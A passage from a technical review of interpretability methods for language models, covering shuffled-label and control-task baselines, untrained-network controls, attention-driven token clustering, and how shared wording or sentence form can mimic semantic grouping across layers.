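In the first two rows, the neural network scored only 0.1 points higher on real tags but was far better at memorising, so its higher score is weak evidence that it found more grammar in the vectors.

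The last two rows support the objection. With the same probe, control accuracy fell by 13 points when the weights were random. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the vectors. This complicates comparisons between layers, but doesn't affect comparisons between two probes on the same hidden states.

ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The same could happen in small transformers, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that exact tokens are hardest to identify around the middle of the network. Selectivity could then peak there even if accuracy on the real task were the same at every layer. Plotting accuracy on the real and shuffled labels separately would show whether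 this had happened.

Selectivity can be negative even when a probe finds something real. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the distance between grammatically linked words, which depends on the sentence and is harder to read from the hidden states than a word's identity. For short word sequences, none of the test sequences occurred in training, so the control probe did worse than a constant guess and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

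A control task has little to measure when training and test share no words, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues about its own experiments. The same applies to a list of ten different animals, since memorising a label for "cat" doesn't help with "eagle". With one example per item, a control task is the same as an ordinary shuffle, although some recent work uses the name for both. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), for instance, uses "control task" to mean giving each question a random answer.

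### Shuffled labels on recent small models

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, shuffled labels in the ordinary way. They trained linear probes on 16 models of 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The probes classified sets of documents by whether they answered a question, failed to answer it, or gave conflicting answers. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. Four of the smaller models show the same contrast:

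| Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.69 | 0.328 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.75 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.85 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 0.335 |

Guessing on the 1,435 test examples would give an average score of 0.333, with a standard deviation of about 0.012, and the shuffled scores match this. The real scores therefore don't come from an uneven mix of classes or from a probe that can fit any labels. Huq and colleagues chose each model's best layer on separate validation examples, so the search over layers did not inflate the test results.

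The shuffle doesn't identify the property that the probes used. A separate classifier given only the words of the questions and documents scored 0.356, so simple differences in vocabulary are an unlikely explanation for the probes' results.

### Shuffling layers keeps every value on the curve

Shuffling the layers can't test whether any one layer groups prompts by meaning, because each layer's convergence index is computed only from that layer's vectors. If the vectors from layer 9 move to position 2, their index moves with them. GPT-2's peak would move along the curve, but its value would still be 0.41.

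Shuffling the layers destroys the order of the values, and with it any smooth rise. Thirteen different values have about 6.2 billion possible orders, and only one of them rises all the way. Pandey and colleagues used a single reordering with a fixed seed, and they conclude from the loss of the rise that the order of the layers is responsible for the convergence. But a shuffle would usually also break the rise in the earlier example of a shrinking shared direction, where the grouping of the prompts never changed.

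Shuffling the layers is also not a fair test of whether a trend exists. Each layer adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar vectors and similar indices. Even a curve that drifted up and down at random would usually look smoother than its shuffled version.

Shuffling the layers changes the curvature of a prompt's path, but the average over all possible orders is exactly 120° for any prompt whose vectors differ from layer to layer. For any three points on the path, the turn at the middle one is 180° minus the triangle's angle at that point. The triangle's three angles add up to 180°, so if each point is equally likely to be in the middle, the average turn is 180° − 60° = 120°. Averaged over all orders, the difference in curvature between reasoning problems and simple phrases would therefore be zero, whether the original difference came from difficulty,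 prompt length or anything else.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used a sounder way to exchange layers when it compared how well different layers of GPT-2 and Mistral predict brain activity. Taking a pair of layers at a time, it computed the difference in accuracy for each participant, then reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences, repeating this 10,000 times. Reversing a sign is the same as swapping the two layers for that participant, so this directly tests whether one layer predicts better than the other.

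For the convergence index, categories could take the place of participants, ideally each with its own outsiders so that the differences are independent. Three categories would be too few because they allow only eight patterns of signs. Even if all three had a higher index at layer 9 than at layer 3, the one-sided p-value would be 1/8. With five categories, the p-value could be as low as 1/32.

A researcher can also test the rise by keeping the layers in order and shuffling the category labels, using the same shuffled labels at every layer. The rise passes this test if the index increases more from early to late layers for the real categories than for the random groups. Passing wouldn't show that the layers had tightened the categories, because a shrinking shared direction enlarges any gap that already exists.

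## Would an untrained network show the same grouping?

An untrained network can group prompts that share words or have similar lengths, but it has no basis for placing "cat" nearer to "eagle" than to "ferry". To use one as a control, a researcher keeps the model's architecture, replaces the learned weights with random numbers and runs the same prompts through it. Any grouping that remains cannot come from training, though it can come from the prompts' tokens, their order or their length.

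### What random weights can still group

Before training, every token has a random vector, and two random vectors with 768 dimensions are almost at right angles. A token that occurs in two prompts has the same vector in both. "A small cat" and "a small dog" share two of their three tokens, so the averages of their token vectors have a cosine of about 2/3, ignoring position vectors and start markers. Scaled to length 1, these averages are 0.82 apart, compared with 1.41 for prompts that share no tokens. A category built from such overlapping prompts would have a convergence index of about 0.60 before the first layer. Pandey and colleagues report average peaks of 0.41 to 0.58, all lower than this.

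Prompt length can have a similar effect in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token. Suppose the position vectors initially have the same magnitude as the token vectors. All one-token prompts contain the same position vector, so they are 1.00 apart instead of 1.41. A ten-token sentence averages over ten positions and is about 1.30 from a single word. The index for ten animal words would then be 0.26 in an untrained network if the outsiders were 20 single words and 120 such sentences. If Pandey and colleagues counted all their other prompts as outsiders, their missing figure for untrained networks could be well above zero.

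An untrained network only partly controls for surface overlap, because training also makes a network sensitive to surface properties that random weights don't capture. "Cat" and "cats" are different tokens with unrelated random vectors, and a random vector doesn't reflect how common its word is. If the emotion words were rarer than the animal words, a trained model might separate them by frequency. The untrained network would show no grouping, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the trained model had grouped the words by meaning.

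### Randomising the embeddings, the layers or both

A researcher can randomise the whole network, only the embeddings, or only the layers above them. The choice matters most for single words.

| Random part | Can single one-token words group by meaning? | Can prompts that share words group? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and layers | only by chance | yes |
| Embeddings only | only by chance | yes |
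| Layers only | yes, if the embeddings already group them | yes |

The results in the first two rows follow from a symmetry. If the embeddings are random, a network in which "eagle" and "ferry" have swapped vectors is as likely as the original. The convergence index among 30 one-token words, averaged over many random draws, is therefore zero at every layer, whatever the layers contain. A fully random network is almost certain to pass this test, so its result shows only that the grouping needed some learning, which could be in the embeddings alone.

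Putting trained embeddings under random layers is more informative. If the index in this network is as high as in the trained one, training the layers added nothing to the grouping. Random layers may well preserve much of what the embeddings contain. In the untrained networks of Pandey and colleagues, vectors at neighbouring layers had cosines above 0.92. If the changes across twelve layers pointed in unrelated directions, the last vector would still have a cosine of at least 0.37 with the embedding. The exact figure would differ with trained embeddings, because their lengths differ from those of random ones. The researcher should repeat the test with several random draws of the layers.

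### How attention clusters tokens without learning

Random layers don't only add noise, since attention can also pull the tokens of a prompt together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles on a sphere and depth as time. In their simplest model, token $i$ moves according to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\right), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}$$

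Here $x_i$ is the token's vector, scaled to length 1, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the movement that would change its length. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on those similar to it. A higher $\beta$ puts more of the weight on the most similar tokens.

With at least three dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point. The proof is simplest when all tokens start in the same half of the sphere. The token furthest from the middle of that half can only move inwards, because the others pull it that way. The tokens keep moving closer together, and their distance from the final point falls exponentially. Tokens at random positions almost surely start in the same half if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, which is true of short prompts in GPT-2.

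The simplified model has a single attention head, no feed-forward blocks and no causal mask, so tokens attend in both directions. Its weights are the same at every layer, and its value matrix, which transforms vectors before attention mixes them, is the identity. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that the choice of value matrix strongly affects how tokens cluster. Without normalisation, and after a rescaling that offsets the growth of the vectors, an identity matrix sends tokens to the corners of a polytope from almost every starting arrangement. A value matrix with one dominant positive eigenvalue can instead send them to up to three parallel planes.

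The merging can also take extremely long. Two tokens at right angles give each other 27% of their attention when $\beta$ is 1, but less than 0.005% when it is 10. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that well-separated groups stay apart for a time of at least

$$T = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the groups and $\alpha$ is the highest cosine between tokens in different groups. In their simulation of five tokens with $\beta = 4$, two tight groups had formed by about time 9 and stayed in place until about time 356. Such long-lived but temporary groups are called metastable clusters. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, adds that common normalisation schemes change the speed of contraction, so these times don't translate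 directly into numbers of layers.

A real untrained network has different random weights at each layer. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, modelled this case, again without feed-forward blocks or a causal mask, and found that clustering can still arise. Clustering is slow when attention is sharp, because each token then attends almost entirely to one other token, and different tokens rarely attend to the same one.

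Randomness can also change where the tokens end up. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) randomised only the value matrices and proved that two tokens either merge or end at opposite points of the sphere. Ending at opposite points has a positive probability only if $\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, $\beta$ must be above about 3.7.

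### Token clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, tested these predictions on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT is a relative of BERT that applies one block with the same weights repeatedly, as in the theory. The prompts ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens and included a Wikipedia article, program code and an excerpt from the *Iliad*. One measure was the share of token pairs within a prompt whose cosine exceeded 0.9:

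| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 layers | about 0 | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, extended to as many as 48 layers | up to about 1.0 | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01–0.16 | about 0.75 |
| GPT-2 Small | up to 0.87–0.97 | not tested |

In ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large, the learned weights slowed the collapse. Tokens in trained ALBERT settled into several lasting groups, while those in the untrained version formed many brief groups that then all merged. BERT's tokens also clustered, but there was no random-weight control, so it is unclear what its training contributed.

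The trained GPT-2 Small had more close pairs than the untrained GPT-2 Large, so the finding that training resists collapse may not extend to GPT-2 Small. A high share of close pairs can also result from anisotropy, even if the tokens don't form separate groups.

The post also tested the theory's explanation for the clustering. In the idealised model, an energy that increases as tokens align can never fall from one layer to the next. This energy fell at least once on every prompt in every trained model, so some tokens must have moved apart. It rose steadily in untrained ALBERT when $\beta$ was low, but it also fell on most prompts in untrained GPT-2 Large, so a fall is not a reliable sign of learning.

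The untrained control was most useful for testing a claim about attention heads. In trained GPT-2, every head appeared to divide the tokens into separate groups, which looked like learned behavior. Untrained GPT-2 Large gave the same result, because the causal mask alone produces that pattern in the measure. The post therefore withdrew its conclusion for GPT-2. In ALBERT, which has no causal mask, only the trained version had heads that appeared to group tokens this way.

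### Tokens in one prompt and prompts in one category

These clusters consist of tokens that attend to each other within one prompt. But categories group separate prompts, whose tokens can't attend to each other. Even if all the tokens of "a small cat" merged into one point, that point could lie anywhere relative to the one for "a small dog". The word "cat" on its own is a single token in GPT-2, so it has no other token to merge with.

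Attention could still affect the distances between prompts indirectly, because the same weights act on all of them. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) analyses a model with a causal mask and the same weights at every layer. The first token attends only to itself, so if the value matrix has a single largest positive eigenvalue, repeated multiplication by that matrix drives the token towards one of two opposite points. In that case, thirty one-token prompts would end up in two clusters, depending on which side of a dividing plane their embeddings started.

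If the embeddings were random, the side a word fell on would have nothing to do with its category. But trained embeddings might already place most of the animals on one side and most of the vehicles on the other, and untrained layers would then turn a slight difference into a nearly complete split. The effect should be weaker in GPT-2, which has only twelve layers, each with its own weights. Running trained embeddings through layers with random weights would measure this effect directly.

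### Untrained models can resemble each other more than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used models with random weights to test how much of the similarity between language models comes from training. They ran 800 reasoning problems through 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, kept the last token's vector and compared every pair of models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less similar.

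Part of the gap may come from the measure. With 800 problems, two sets of independent random vectors would score about 0.66 at 1,536 dimensions and 0.84 at 4,096. Trained models often concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this chance score.

Usama and Chang's second measure, which is harder to dismiss, was how far two models agreed on each problem's five nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, while neighbours chosen at random would overlap by less than 0.01. If all the weights were random, the untrained models can only have agreed because of the architecture and the text, including its words, length and format. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would make such agreement easier. Usama and Chang don't explain how they randomised the weights, so trained embeddings might also have contributed.

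They also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer and 0.944 in the middle layers, and attribute the rise to learned transformations. But their untrained models reached 0.864, which contradicts this explanation. Even unrelated vectors would score far above zero, so the 0.000 probably means that every problem ended with the same token, which would leave no differences between the problems at that layer.

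None of these figures show whether untrained models group prompts by category, because neither measure uses category labels. They do weaken the common argument that agreement between models is evidence of learning. Pandey and colleagues found similar curves in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, but untrained models can agree even more.

### What "attractor" would have to mean

Calling a cluster an attractor adds a claim about movement. Under Yi's strict definition, an attractor is a stable resting point that draws in every starting position in some region around it. In one of Yi's examples, attention holds the second of two tokens at a point away from both places where the value matrix would send it, and about 38% of random starts end in such an arrangement. The weights are chosen by hand, so an attractor can form without training or meaning.

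Tokens can be close together without having reached an attractor. In metastable clusters, tokens stay together for a very long time, but the clusters eventually merge, so the separate clusters are not final resting points. A twelve-layer model could stop long before that merging became visible. ALBERT would suit a strict test better, because researchers can keep applying its block after the usual last layer. GPT-2 never repeats a layer, so for that model "attractor" can only mean that later layers shrink a displacement.

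A shrinking angle between the original and perturbed states is easy to misread as a return to the original state, because the angle can also shrink when the vector grows. Suppose a researcher pushes a vector of length 10 sideways by 1 unit, which turns it by 5.7°. If later layers add another 10 units in the original direction, the angle falls to 2.9°, although the displacement is still 1 unit.

A better test would replace GPT-2's layer 6 hidden state for "cat" with blends of the states for "cat" and "ferry" in different proportions, then run the remaining layers. If the categories are attractors, blends that are mostly "cat" should end up near the animals and blends that are mostly "ferry" near the vehicles, with an abrupt switch in between. If the categories are only clusters, the blends should stay spread out between them.

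If blends of "cat" and "eagle" showed the same switch, the attractors would belong to single words rather than to categories. The researcher should also repeat the test with random layers above the trained embeddings, because a switch there would not depend on anything the layers had learned.

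## Could shared words or sentence form explain the grouping?

Shared words and sentence form could explain much of the grouping in most studies so far, and single words may already be grouped by category before the first transformer layer runs. Tests that separate wording from meaning find an effect of meaning in the later layers, but wording still affects the distances between representations at every layer.

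### A category can exist before the first layer

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes two possibilities for the fixed vectors in the embedding table. They may already be rich in meaning, or they may be placeholders that acquire meaning only through attention.

For categories, there is good evidence that the vectors already carry meaning. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) applied representational similarity analysis to the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B throughout training. The arrangement of the embeddings soon correlated strongly with semantic and syntactic features. Rare words kept a trace of their random starting vectors, which alone might make a category of rare words look looser than a category of common ones.

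The structure may come directly from the training text. *Context Staircase* (2026) used a corpus of 36 billion tokens to calculate which tokens tend to follow each token. In a plot of these statistics, tokens from the same semantic category appeared close together and the days of the week formed a cycle, although no network had processed the text.

This makes it puzzling that the convergence index curves from Pandey and colleagues start near zero. Suppose the embeddings of two animals have a cosine of 0.5, and those of an animal and a vehicle have a cosine of 0.3. Scaled to length 1, the pairs are 1.00 and 1.18 apart, so the index would be 0.18 before any layer has run.

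GPT-2 adds the same position vector to every one-token prompt, which could hide such a category. If that vector were twice as long as the token vectors and at right angles to them, the index would fall to 0.08. Later layers might then only uncover a grouping that the embeddings already contained. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 don't add position vectors to their token embeddings, so a start near zero is harder to explain in those models. Computing the index from the bare token embeddings would show whether the grouping is already there in all three models.

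### A shared form is enough to pass a shuffled-label test

Sentences can also form groups for reasons unrelated to meaning. Prompts that share tokens lie close together even if every token has a random vector, as in an untrained network. Ten animal prompts like "I saw a cat" and ten vehicle prompts like "They bought the ferry" would then have a convergence index of 0.71, because prompts of the same kind share three of their four tokens and prompts of different kinds share none.

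There are 92,378 ways to divide the 20 prompts into two groups of ten, and no other division scores as high. A permutation test over all of them would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

Punctuation can also create groups. If the animal prompts were "cat." and "eagle." and the vehicle prompts had no full stop, the animals would share half their tokens. Their index would be 0.41, the same as the average peak reported for GPT-2. The published prompts don't differ in this way. Prompt length can also create groups, through the position vectors and the very long first vector.

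Topic is a harder case because it is part of meaning. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model groups true statements together, but most of the true statements are about geography and most of the false ones are about medicine. The groups would pass a shuffled-label test and would differ in meaning, but the model might be separating them by topic alone.

### How well does a classifier do without the model?

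One way to measure the effect of wording is to train a classifier on the text alone. The usual input is TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. The classifier is a logistic regression, as in a typical probe.

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared probes with word counts for ten emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 4,000 short descriptions of situations. The best probe, at layer 11, identified the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 10% for guessing. Word counts alone reached 54.6%, which is 83% of the probe's gain over guessing. Many of the descriptions contain words that reveal the emotion. For example, one labelled "afraid" includes "scared", and one labelled "grateful" includes "thankful". A shuffled-label control would not show how much word choice could explain,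 because it would only compare 63.6% with about 10%.

The remaining nine points might not come from the transformer layers either. TF-IDF treats "scared" and "frightened" as unrelated, but their embeddings are probably similar, so a probe trained on one can generalize to the other. A second baseline, a probe trained on the averaged token embeddings, would show how much the layers add.

How much hidden states improve on TF-IDF varies widely between properties. Scores again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe in Gemma-3-12B-IT and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 from hidden states and 0.83 from TF-IDF, and attributes the gap to phrases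 such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

A text-only baseline can be too weak to be a fair test. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score for toxic language was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500, so a small study may underestimate how well the text alone predicts the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four inputs for its baseline, including prompt length alone, and kept the best, which used sequences of three to five characters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's peak score. This is a sensible way to report the result, but the peak is the best score from many layers, which gives the probe an advantage over a baseline with fewer attempts.

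### Surface differences have their own depth curve

Subtracting one baseline score from a whole curve assumes that wording has the same effect at every layer. Braun checked this assumption for the test for benchmark questions in a model's training data. That test uses a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from a reference set that the model has presumably not seen. If the two sets also differ as texts, the probe can separate them by that difference instead.

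To measure this effect, Braun splits the reference set in two by a surface property, choosing the split so that a probe on the averaged embeddings separates the halves about as well as it separates the suspect and reference sets. Braun then trains the same kind of probe on the two halves at every layer. The model has seen neither half, so the resulting curve shows how well a probe can detect a surface difference of that size at each layer.

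Braun ran six such audits on two Pythia models. The texts came from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and from WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date. The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that had no access to the model's layers and used features such as averaged token embeddings, character sequences, length and punctuation.

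| Model | Texts | Accuracy without the layers | Range of the baseline curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Pile, GitHub | 0.490 | 3.9 |
| Pythia-410M | Pile, GitHub | 0.494 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-160M | Pile, Wikipedia | 0.517 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-410M | Pile, Wikipedia | 0.521 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-160M | WikiMIA | 0.856 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-410M | WikiMIA | 0.855 | 12.6 |

The WikiMIA curves rose steeply to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. They came from splitting texts by a surface property, though many researchers would interpret a curve of this shape as a sign of meaning. In Braun's simulations, a test that assumed a flat baseline gave false positives 72% of the time when the surface signal grew by half with depth. When the surface signal faded with depth, the test could not detect real effects.

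Across the six audits, the accuracy without the layers and the range of the curve had a correlation of 0.87, mostly because of the gap between WikiMIA and the Pile. Among the four Pile audits, the correlation is negative, and the two WikiMIA audits have almost the same accuracy but very different ranges. The results show that a large surface difference can produce a large rise and fall with depth, but six audits are too few to predict the size of the rise for a new set of prompts.

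Correcting for the curve is also difficult. Braun applied the method to a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had inserted a random part of a test file into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Inserted and withheld questions were almost indistinguishable as texts (0.508 to 0.515). One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), and it was for the questions inserted 7 times, although 50 repetitions should leave a stronger trace.

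The baseline curve is an estimate that depends on how the reference set is split. When Braun repeated the split eight times per test, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results did. Once the test included this uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the only positive finding was no longer significant. A correction based on 30 prompts would probably be noisier still. Matching the prompts' wording beforehand is safer, as in the Pile audits, where the curves moved by less than four points.

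### Paraphrases against near-copies

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests shared wording against shared meaning. Each test has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses much of the anchor's wording but means something else. For example, the anchor "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" has the paraphrase "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon" and the distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake".

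A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If all three distances were random, a third of the tests would pass. In this example, the anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same words, as in "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", so the embedding layer must fail when its vectors are averaged.

The study ran 125,000 tests built from CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions. It tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce sentence vectors. Errors caused by shared words became less common in the deeper layers but never disappeared. With averaged vectors, the pass rate often dipped around the middle of the network before recovering.

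Distractors beat paraphrases most often in the middle of the network, so the influence of wording doesn't fade steadily with depth. Probes also recover the exact token least well there, and somewhat better in later layers. Wording can therefore still determine which sentences lie close together where the exact token is hard to recover, so poor recovery isn't evidence that a layer has moved from wording to meaning.

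CounterFact is the easier of the two datasets. In one example, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" shares three words with its paraphrase, "Justin Fleming was native to", but only two with its distractor, "Andrew Durante is originally from". A model could pass this test by matching names. The sentence-vector models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation changed.

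### Varying form and topic in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares texts that express the same idea in different forms. Its 688 texts cover seven topics and include "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The post uses sparse autoencoders rather than comparing the hidden states directly. These are separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero.

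Features that responded mainly to one kind of text followed form more than topic. Different forms of the same topic shared few of these specialist features, with an average overlap of 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B, where 1 would mean identical sets. The full lists of features gave the opposite result:

| Average cosine | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different form | 0.503 | 0.825 |
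| Different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

The post concludes that the models' overall representations group texts by meaning, but its matched texts often share most of their words. For example, "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" have six of their eight words in common. Some of the topics, such as formal English and social media posts, are themselves kinds of form. Symbolic notation also appears only in the mathematics texts, so the design does not combine every form with every topic.

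Topic grouping appeared at every tested layer of GPT-2 Small but only at the last tested layer of Gemma. The post describes this as early emergence in GPT-2, but it tested no layer before layer 6 of 12, so the grouping could have been present from the embeddings onwards.

### Keeping the structure and changing the content

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, used much longer texts. The original was a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that defines an AI agent's identity, memory and priorities. Using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Vasilenko compared this document and seven paraphrases of it with seven documents about other agents. At layer 16 of Llama, the average cosine distance was 0.0121 among the original and its paraphrases, and 0.0329 between them and the other documents.

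Part of this gap could come from layout, so Vasilenko wrote three more documents, about an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach, with the original's section headings, command names and length. At layer 16, the distance to these documents was 0.0258, so shared structure accounts for about a third of the gap. The same calculation gives about a quarter at layer 24. Vasilenko reports about 15%, which is closer to the drop in distance divided by the whole distance than to the drop divided by the gap. In Gemma, the drop was not significant at layers 16 and 24, though three documents are too few to rule out a modest effect.

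This control addresses sentence form and layout but not vocabulary. Paraphrases of one agent's description are likely to repeat its special terms, while a document about an accountant uses accounting vocabulary. The grouping also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's vector. Vasilenko suggests that this vector mainly reflects what is needed to predict the next token. Shared vocabulary would produce the same pattern, because an average over some 1,500 tokens depends heavily on which words occur and how often. Comparing how often each word appears in the documents would help decide between the two explanations.

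### Two models can agree about wording

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models with each other instead of measuring groups within one model. The models include GPT-2 and small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For each property, Wu and Khosla used 150 groups of 50 sentences that shared that property. Within each group, they applied representational similarity analysis to each pair of models.

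| Property held fixed | What varies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Words and sentence form | 0.50 |
| Sentence form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |
| Relation described | People or things involved | 0.44 |
| Surrounding context | Sentences within it | 0.46 |
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| None (150 starting sentences) | Everything | 0.48 |

The first row mainly shows agreement about wording and form, because all 50 sentences in a group mean the same thing. Agreement between the models is as high here as it is for sentences with different meanings. This result and the agreement between untrained models are reasons not to infer a shared semantic structure from the similar curves of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5.

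Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences given to one model in each pair. Near the end of the network, paraphrasing lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. This is some of the best evidence that the layers shift from representing which words are present to representing something closer to sentence meaning. But the scrambled text was also unnatural and had no punctuation, which may account for part of the drop to 0.22.

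Results were less encouraging for changes that kept the sentences natural. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" barely affected the correlation. Changing negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18, but this also changed the words used, for example from "Nobody" to "A person".

### A prompt set that crosses meaning with wording

A better test would include every combination of meaning and wording. The smallest version has four sentences:

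| | Meaning A: the dog chases | Meaning B: the cat chases |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | The dog chased the cat | The cat chased the dog |
| Wording 2 | A feline ran from a pursuing hound | A hound ran from a pursuing feline |

The two sentences in each row are near-copies with exactly the same words and different meanings. The two in each column are paraphrases with no words in common. With $d$ as the distance between pooled vectors of length 1, two numbers summarise each layer:

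$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A_1,B_2) + d(B_1,A_2)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A_1,A_2) + d(B_1,B_2)\right]$$

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A_1,A_2) + d(B_1,B_2)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A_1,B_1) + d(A_2,B_2)\right]$$

$M$ compares sentences that differ in both wording and meaning with sentences that differ only in wording, so a positive value indicates an effect of meaning. $W$ is positive when near-copies are closer together than paraphrases. With mean pooling, $M$ is exactly zero at the embedding layer because near-copies have the same average vector there. So $M$ can't start with a grouping inherited from the embeddings, unlike the convergence index for single words.

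The two wordings also name the animals in opposite orders. A model that represented only which animal comes first would place "The dog chased the cat" closer to the sentence with the opposite meaning, because that sentence begins with "A hound". This would make $M$ negative.

Ten templates (pairs of wordings like these) with four pairs of animals each would give 160 prompts, about as many as Pandey and colleagues used. To test $M$, a researcher can flip its sign at random, using the same flip for all four sets from a template. Ten templates allow 1,024 sign patterns, enough for a p-value just below 0.001. Prompts of this kind take work to write. Wu and Khosla had a second language model audit their generated groups, automatically rejected sets with repetitive openings, and discarded at least 29,780 sentences.

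A probe can learn from the same prompts to identify whether the larger animal does the chasing. It should be trained on eight templates and tested on the other two. A classifier that counts single words will score exactly 50%, because near-copies have the same word counts but opposite answers. A classifier that counts word pairs could learn that "dog chased" means the larger animal is chasing, but this won't help with a verb that wasn't in its training prompts.

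| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $M$ stays near zero | The distances don't reflect who chases whom, though a probe may still find it |
| $M$ becomes negative | The distances follow the order of the nouns more than their roles |
| $M$ becomes positive, $W$ stays positive | The layers add meaning, but wording has the larger effect |
| $M$ becomes positive, $W$ becomes negative | Meaning outweighs wording at that depth |
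| The probe succeeds only on familiar templates | It learned their word combinations |
| A text-only classifier succeeds on new templates | The prompts give away the answer and need rewriting |

The third result seems the most likely, because the influence of wording persisted in the tests with paraphrases and distractors. $M$ may be small, since swapping roles changed the agreement between models very little.

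A researcher could test categories such as animals and vehicles with words that belong to both, as in "At the zoo we saw a jaguar" and "At the garage we saw a jaguar". The final word has the same embedding in both sentences, so if its vector moves towards those of other vehicles in the second sentence, the transformer layers must have moved it. As a control, the researcher could replace "jaguar" with "table" in both sentences. If "table" moves just as far towards the vehicles, the layers have only added the sentence's topic to the vector of its last word.

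## At what depth do other measurements find meaning?

Other measurements find meaning at almost every depth, from the first tenth of a network to its last few layers. Much of the disagreement comes from studies using "meaning" for different things, such as the tense of a verb or the subject of an exam question. But even with the same models and words, changing the surrounding text can shift the depth by more than a third of the network.

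### Grammar first, meaning later: BERT in 2019

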